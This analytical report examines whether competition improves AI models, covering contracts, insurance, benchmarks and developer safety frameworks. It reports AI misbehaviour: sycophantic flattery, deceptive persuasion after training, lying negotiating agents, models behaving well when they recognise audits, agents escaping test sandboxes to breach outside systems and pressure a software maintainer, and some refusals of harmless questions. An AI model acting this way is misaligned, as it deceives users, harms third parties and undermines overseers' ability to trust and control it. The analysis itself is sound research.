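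A company that chooses a cheap, less accurate model may still care about quality. Suppose a cheap model gets 65% of a company's coding tasks right at $1 an attempt, and an expensive one gets 85% right at $10. Each undetected failure costs the buyer *h*. The expected cost of a task is then

Expensive model: 10 + 0.15*h*

Cheap model: 1 + 0.35*h*.

The two are equal when *h* is $45, so the expensive model is the better buy only if a failure costs the company more than that.

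If automatic tests catch every failure, the company can do better still by trying the cheap model first and sending only the failed tasks to the expensive one. This costs $1 + 0.35 × $10 = $4.50 per task and solves at least as many tasks as using the expensive model alone. Cheap, unreliable models are therefore most attractive where failures are easy to see. The danger is that a buyer may think *h* is $5 because it has never noticed the $500 failures or because somebody else pays for them.

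Price per token can make a good-value model look expensive. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) compared models' cost per finished task at a fixed standard of quality. Claude Opus 4.8 had one of the highest prices per token but came out as the best value, at about $2.56 for a typical business task. Buyers who compare cost per finished task will sometimes pay more per token, which gives developers a reason to improve. This incentive covers only the faults that would lead a buyer to count a task as unfinished.

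### Who pays under the contract

A buyer who can't detect a fault could ask the developer to guarantee that it won't happen, but developers promise rather little. In the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic were using in 2025, neither company guaranteed that a model's answers would be accurate. Both agreed to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, and they limited their liability for most other losses to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

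If the travel company pays five cents per conversation, its fees come to about $180,000 a year. Suppose the chatbot then deletes two million bookings on a holiday weekend, at a cost of $100 each, or $200 million in total. Under terms like these, the travel company could recover less than a thousandth of that from the developer. The travellers never agreed to the limit, and they can claim against the travel company, as Moffatt did against Air Canada. The worse the accident, the smaller the share of the loss the developer has to pay under the contract, which weakens its incentive to prevent disasters.

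*Enterprise AI has a trust problem* (Strauss, 2026) argues that business buyers need contractual guarantees of a model's output instead of a promise of "best effort". There is a good economic case for this, because buyers could learn which model was better by comparing the guarantees. A developer whose chatbot misquotes a travel company's refund rule once in 2,000 conversations would pay a tenth as much under the same guarantee as one whose chatbot does so once in 200, so it could offer more generous terms. But the travel company also causes some of the errors, by giving the chatbot an out-of-date policy or careless instructions, and a guarantee would give it less reason to be careful. Developers would therefore have to solve the attribution problem of working out whose fault each error was.

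In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) argues that vendors pass too much of the risk to customers. Sweeney doesn't expect contracts alone to fix this, because contracts pay out only after the damage is done. In 2011, Sweeney recalls, a database software supplier stopped supporting a type of server on which many companies ran their most important systems, and those companies had no alternative despite their contracts.

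Buyers don't seem to be withholding money until they get better terms. Sweeney cites a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 85% of the heads of business functions intended to spend more on AI this year, though only 22% of organisations had extended it across several business units or put it first in their plans. Gartner has also criticised vendors for "agent washing", or selling ordinary chatbots and automation tools as AI agents. Vendors would find this hard to do if buyers could easily tell the difference.

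### Whether insurers will cover AI errors

An insurer can discover rare failures more easily than any of its clients can, because it sees all of their claims. A thousand companies that each have 140 conversations a day have about 51 million a year in total, which is enough to rule out failure rates above one in 17 million. The insurer could then charge a lower premium to clients that used the safer model, so premiums would reflect a difference in safety that no client could detect alone.

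Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One reason for caution is that thousands of companies may use the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

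These steps show that insurers can change what they cover before a triggering accident, but doing so may not improve AI. An uninsured travel company might limit what its chatbot can do, press the developer for a better model, or accept the risk.

Other insurers do sell protection against AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy designed by the start-up Armilla. The policy pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot that was right 95% of the time is later right only 85% of the time. Checking a few hundred answers is enough to reveal a drop of that size. But a model that has always deleted one record in five million hasn't become worse, so this kind of policy does little about the failures that buyers are least able to find themselves.

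### When users prefer the worse answer

Better detection doesn't improve quality if customers like the fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI later said it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the company thought its changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

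OpenAI's users rewarded flattery when they judged one answer at a time, but after a few days of public discussion they objected to it loudly enough that the company reversed course. Public embarrassment was enough, without a new law or a major disaster. However, the flattery was blatant enough to be funny, and a milder version might have kept its good ratings without provoking complaints.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training a model to win people over. They gave real product descriptions, biographies of political candidates and news articles to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each source, a model wrote two competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Another AI model, playing twenty different people, read both versions, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the original model to write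 more like the winners. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the comments.

Finally, the trained model competed against the untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked both models' output for harmful content. The table gives the results for the method that used the comments.

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won after training | Harmful output before | Harmful output after |
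|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. When real people compared pairs of sales pitches, they chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly as the simulated readers had predicted.

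The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. When El and Zou ran the check three times on the untrained model's pitches, the measured rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a difference of four pitches could easily be noise. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, is much larger than the variation between checks.

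The results also depended on how the simulated readers were described. When they were described only by age, income and similar details instead of a biography, training still increased misrepresentation and populist language on average. However, the average effect on election disinformation disappeared, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

More importantly, the simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or warn anyone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims and punish false ones. Their experiment is best understood as a test of what competition rewards when buyers judge a product only by its description.

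### Whether later experiments agree

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI models bargain over groceries and trained one, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible. In several versions of the training, it got better deals and became less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the outcome favoured the seller, and the two were worse off in total than untrained models.

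Dishonesty wasn't always profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five untrained models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those that knew the other side's limit tended to mislead that side about their own, but usually got less than half of the gains from the trade. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another for work, and permission to deceive made them lie more often but no more successful.

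Other work suggests that competition encourages lying more when rival products are similar. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) built simulated marketplaces from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. AI sellers hardly ever invented features for distinctive products, but did so much more often when rivals were selling nearly the same thing. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) likewise found that persuasive presentation gave the greatest advantage when competing platforms offered identical items. Sellers can't stand out by accurately describing a product that their rivals also sell, so they have to find some other way. AI developers could face the same temptation to lie if their models become hard for buyers to tell apart.

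The evidence that competitive training itself causes the dishonesty is weaker. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fifty steps of training towards business goals raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Models may also mislead without such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival businesses and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims that the sender could have checked. More capable models were no less likely to send misaligned emails.

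## Whether AI models have become more accurate, and whether competition is the cause

Buyers have trouble measuring a model's quality, but researchers can do it for them by putting the same questions to successive models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, began such a test, *AA-Omniscience*, in November 2025. The test has 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero. The final score can range from −100 to 100.

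In Artificial Analysis' first results, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. As it added newer models, the top score rose to 33 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and later to 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

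The published scores, accuracy rates and hallucination rates imply roughly these results for every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder version) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

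Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't know the answer, it still makes one up more than half the time.

Google's models changed more in this respect. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which was a little under 30%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%. But a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. A tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, once led this ranking with 1%, presumably by declining to answer nearly every question. Small gains between versions also deserve some caution, because in August Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of its tests, which raised scores slightly.

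Progress has been less impressive on invented software packages. A model that writes code often names ready-made packages for the programmer to install, and some of them don't exist. Installing one usually fails, but a criminal can register the invented name and publish malware under it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same prompts an earlier team had given models from 2023 and 2024. Open-weight models in the earlier study invented 21.7% of the packages they named. The one open-weight model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%. But the best new model invented 3.63%, compared with 3.59% for the best old one.

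Churilov also removed false alarms, which lowered the new models' rates by about a fifth. The same correction would probably lower the old figures too, so the best models may have become slightly worse. Some of the five models were small or did little reasoning before they answered, and larger models might do better. The pattern is consistent with developers fixing a fault until they are no worse than their rivals and then stopping, but the remaining errors may also be harder to remove.

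### Easy questions asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measured accuracy and reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had to solve the original without tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

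Eighteen models answered each question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The strict score punishes even a single slip. If a model answers one version correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

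C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. With one mistake this is 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four versions, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 gets only a third of the marks for that group.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It actually scored 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A travel company would find these consistent errors much more easily in a trial than errors that come and go. Across all 18 models, however, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others.

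About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed. Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 97.5% on maths and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

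Consistency has improved from one version of a model to the next. The strict score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's models lost some marks by refusing harmless questions or running out of space. If those failures count as correct answers, the Fable score still rises, from 55% to 77%.

Each question was one that some earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. People also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, and the researchers didn't test whether people could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

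### Whether AI agents have become more reliable

A chatbot that can change bookings is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some tasks were very close to the travel company's, with simulated airline customers who wanted refunds, cancellations or booking changes. Others required browsing the web and working with files. The agents tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and deliberately made the agents' tools fail.

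Over these two years, reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others. All three developers' models performed at about the same level. The newest agents broke rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. But agents still often completed a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. Of the rules the researchers checked on the airline tasks, agents most often broke the one against charging or refunding the wrong amount.

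The researchers designed their measure of consistency to be independent of accuracy, which can make progress look slower than a buyer would find it. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an old agent always completes five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five. A new agent always completes eight and completes the other two on four attempts out of five. Accuracy rises from 50% to 96%, yet average consistency falls from 1 to 0.87. The travel company would much rather have the new agent, which also completes eight tasks on every attempt instead of five.

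Other research suggests that better models can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, with three tries at diagnosing the causes of failures. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. But Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some tries and not others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Such gains may not carry over to long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found, across 23,392 runs, that agents' reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex, which tests of short tasks would miss.

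### Automated audits of behaviour

There is less evidence on alignment. Rinehart gives no figures for how much Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models improved during 2025 on Petri, the automated audit. Anthropic also uses the scores to guide its alignment work, and changes that researchers choose because they raise a test score may improve behaviour less outside the test.

A model may also behave well in an audit because it recognises the test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the audits, the auditor records misconduct in 8% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80%, the auditor records misconduct in 2%, although customers would see no difference. Auditors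 therefore need to measure how often a model recognises the test before anyone can interpret a fall in recorded misconduct.

### How competition over test scores can reward errors

Developers also compete for high places in published rankings, and some tests favour a model that guesses when uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that they asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

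Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* points from answering and none from declining, so it should always guess. Now suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The model then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* quotes an instruction that states this rule openly: "Answer only if you are >75% confident".

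The penalty can change which developer's model scores higher. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first guesses and gets six right, while the second answers "I don't know."

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 70 |
| One point | 52 | 70 |
| Three points | 4 | 70 |

If a ranking doesn't penalise wrong answers, the developer of the more honest model places lower. A travel company that has to honour mistaken refund promises would prefer that model, but may never try it if the company chooses from the top of the ranking. Competition then encourages hallucination even though buyers dislike it. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to the statistics of how models first learn from text, so better scoring wouldn't remove every false answer.

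In a later version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues propose adding explicit penalties to well-known tests, since tests for hallucinations rarely appear on leaderboards. At least one prominent ranking has moved in this direction. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added its hallucination test to its main index and dropped MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

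Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now assigns 10% of the index to accuracy on that test and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Of these 15 points, the model that guesses in the example would get 7.6 and the one that declines would get 12. A further 5% comes from a test of office work that gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while doing it. But other parts of the index, including a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions worth 10%, still score a wrong answer the same as no answer. Developers also choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report results from capability tests, but few report results from tests of responsible behaviour.

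### Whether competition caused the improvement

Factual accuracy rose steeply between November 2025 and late 2026, with no obvious disaster involving false answers to explain it. This suggests that improvement doesn't always require an accident, at least for faults that users encounter often. It doesn't show that competition was responsible, because developers also had more computing power and better methods, and some researchers would have worked on hallucinations out of curiosity or ambition even if their employer had no rivals.

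Computing power is especially hard to separate from competition, because rivalry may be the reason developers buy so much of it. If a developer doubles its computing budget to keep up with a rival and its error rate falls as a result, competition caused the improvement through computing power. A study that compared only developers with equal computing power would miss that effect. Ideally, researchers would compare each developer's models with the ones it would have built without rivals, but nobody can observe those.

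The similarity of the leading models doesn't settle the question either. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 only 22 points separated the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on a rating based on people's votes. At that gap, people would prefer the first model to the fourth only about 53% of the time. Competition could produce this similarity, but so could published research, similar suppliers and employees who move between companies.

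None of the work on accuracy, consistency or alignment discussed here isolates the effect of competition. Kelly, Rabanser and Churilov measured quality but not how much competition the models' developers faced. Rinehart connects competition to better alignment tools but doesn't test the connection.

Researchers could test whether competition makes models more accurate by comparing markets, as the hospital studies did. This would be better than comparing developers, because the largest ones face much the same competitive pressure. If competition matters, models should improve faster at programming, where customers can change models within a week, than in a specialised field with only one good supplier. Researchers would need to check that the two fields had been improving at the same rate before their levels of competition diverged.

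Researchers could also compare faults that buyers notice with faults they don't. General progress should affect both kinds, since they occur in the same model with the same computing power. If competition improves quality, the simplest prediction is that the faults buyers notice will shrink faster. Rabanser and colleagues' results don't fit that prediction. They cite a study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, yet agents' consistency improved little. Agents improved more at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, which most customers probably never check. But consistency may be harder to improve, so a fair comparison would need faults that are about equally hard to fix.

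A rival's release offers another way to test whether competition makes models more accurate. Suppose a rival releases a model that is much better at following refund rules but no better at translation. One developer sells mainly to travel companies, and another has few such customers. The table shows how far each developer's errors fall over the next six months.

| Fall in errors per 1,000 tasks | Refund rules | Translation | Difference |
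|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with many travel customers | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer with few travel customers | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The estimated effect of the rival's release is 6 − 2, or four fewer refund errors per 1,000 tasks. Better general methods should reduce translation errors too, and a breakthrough specific to refund rules should help both developers. The estimate is valid only if the two differences would have been the same without the release. This assumption is hard to establish when developers release new models every few months, and a model released six weeks after a rival's was probably already in training when the rival's came out. Small updates to existing models might show a response more clearly, because developers can make them quickly.

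Google's models began to hallucinate less after Artificial Analysis started publishing and ranking hallucination rates, so Google appears to have been responding to this new competition. But Google may have started the work earlier, and Anthropic's models were also ranked but did not improve similarly.

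## What AI developers did about costly precautions before and after incidents

Customers soon notice when a chatbot stops misquoting the refund rule, but not when its developer guards the model's files better or spends six weeks looking for faults that would have hurt people other than the customer. Precautions like these take up a developer's time or reduce its sales, and win it little business, so they are a harder test than accuracy of whether competition improves quality. The events just before each precaution give some idea of whether a rival's example, a law or an accident prompted it.

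### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months and other developers took much longer.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic | What came just before |
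|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Voluntary safety promises to the White House in July |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Anthropic's policy, and an international AI summit in Britain in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Both earlier frameworks, with a summit in Seoul days away |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | A deadline that month, which companies had accepted in Seoul |
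| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (fuller version) | 17 and 23 | The same deadline |

OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly enough that imitation is plausible, and their frameworks share a basic structure that matches particular precautions to each level of danger. Adler cited the 17 months Meta took to follow as evidence that a race to the top is slow. The date also suggests that Meta was responding less to Anthropic than to a deadline it had accepted in front of governments. Anthropic's example may still have mattered indirectly by giving governments something to ask for.

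No disaster preceded any of these frameworks, so developers can adopt this kind of precaution without one. But following a framework can be harder than publishing it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases in which developers published a framework and then didn't follow it. xAI's fuller framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding.

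OpenAI's case is less clear. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's safety framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI hadn't shown its safeguards met the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before customers started using the model.

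California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but each still writes its own. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would matter little to a developer that would lose $200 million by delaying a release for six weeks, although the developer might worry more about the publicity.

Anthropic's framework led to at least one precaution. In May 2025 the company began using stricter safeguards on its most capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. No attack prompted the change. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out that its models had reached the level at which its policy required the safeguards, and it says the policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger ones. Some other companies have since added similar filters. In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed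 its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Anthropic also describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if a precaution threatened its market position.

### Clauses that let a developer match a weaker rival

Some frameworks let a developer lower its precautions if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 and promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

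The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, accepts that it is generally sensible for a company to ask how much risk its model adds. But it objects to using rivals' models as the baseline, because total risk stays the same only under certain conditions.

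Accidents don't meet those conditions, since more people get hurt when more people use an unsafe model. Suppose a careful developer has 80 million users and a careless one has 20 million. A model gives dangerous health advice to one user in a million with safeguards and five in a million without them. If only the careless developer lacks safeguards, 180 people get dangerous advice, 80 from the careful developer's model and 100 from the careless developer's. If the careful developer drops its safeguards too, the total rises to 500.

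A developer may also misjudge its rivals, because it can't easily measure another company's model or see all its safeguards. Suppose it has five rivals with adequate precautions and a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one's precautions to be weak enough to justify lowering its own. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

GovAI also worries that if many companies have such clauses, a single careless release could lead several of them to lower their precautions at once. Standards could also slip slowly. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the risk more than doubles after eight steps, though no single step looks alarming.

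### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic's announcement adds that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger level, that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.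 The research organisation RAND described one security standard, designed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

No incident came just before the decision. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise in advance because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep. According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

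Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives another reason. The threat of having to stop created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous enough to require stopping. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Still, the same problem would affect any rule that lets a company judge its own models when one possible answer would be ruinous for the company. He also points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

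Critics saw the change as proof that such promises don't survive competition. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had brought the race on themselves by resisting regulation for years. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

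The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The commitment doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to weaken its precautions. Such a race may also be the most likely situation, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

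Anthropic replaced the old promise with public but non-binding safety goals and a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders can therefore learn more about its precautions than before, although the precautions are less certain. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, according to the changelog of a later version.

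### What the companies changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep models off the internet. Several AI agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the breach, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

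OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the break-in. According to the technical report accompanying *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used internal software to message each other in May, and compromised the same software in early July, causing an outage. Neither event led to changes that prevented the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI published a plan to isolate its tests better, monitor agents' reasoning, change how it trains and audits models, and handle incidents through one central process.

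According to the technical report, the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Their absence from the tests was partly deliberate, because OpenAI had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. But it is still consistent with the view that precautions are strongest where a failure would harm customers, since the victim here was another company and the model that did most of the damage wasn't on sale.

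The incident also led Anthropic, a rival, to search about 141,000 test records for similar problems. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered in August while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, a mistake in setting up the test had connected the model to the internet.

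OpenAI was slower to disclose its other cases. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI hadn't made public (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Reuters story may have hastened these steps, but OpenAI had already promised in August to improve how it handled incidents.

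By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). It had also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to an Axios report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026). Pausing training is expensive, and customers don't see it. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. It rated two of the latest "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

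In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to plan stricter rules. The strong reaction to modest harm suggests that secrecy and the choice of victim can matter as much as the damage.

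### Whether the July test made Claude safer

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. After the incident, the institute stopped allowing internet access as standard in these tests.

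Newer Claude models seem much better behaved. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*, 2026).

The dates don't establish that the July test led to this improvement. By October the institute had replayed its scenario with newer Claude models and found that they attacked less often. If Anthropic began the work after the test, it had about three months to change its training and finish those models. That is possible because the last stages of training can be quick, but the work may just as well have been under way before July. The sandbox results compare finished models and don't show when the training changed. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore not evidence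 for or against the view that developers improve their models only after an incident.

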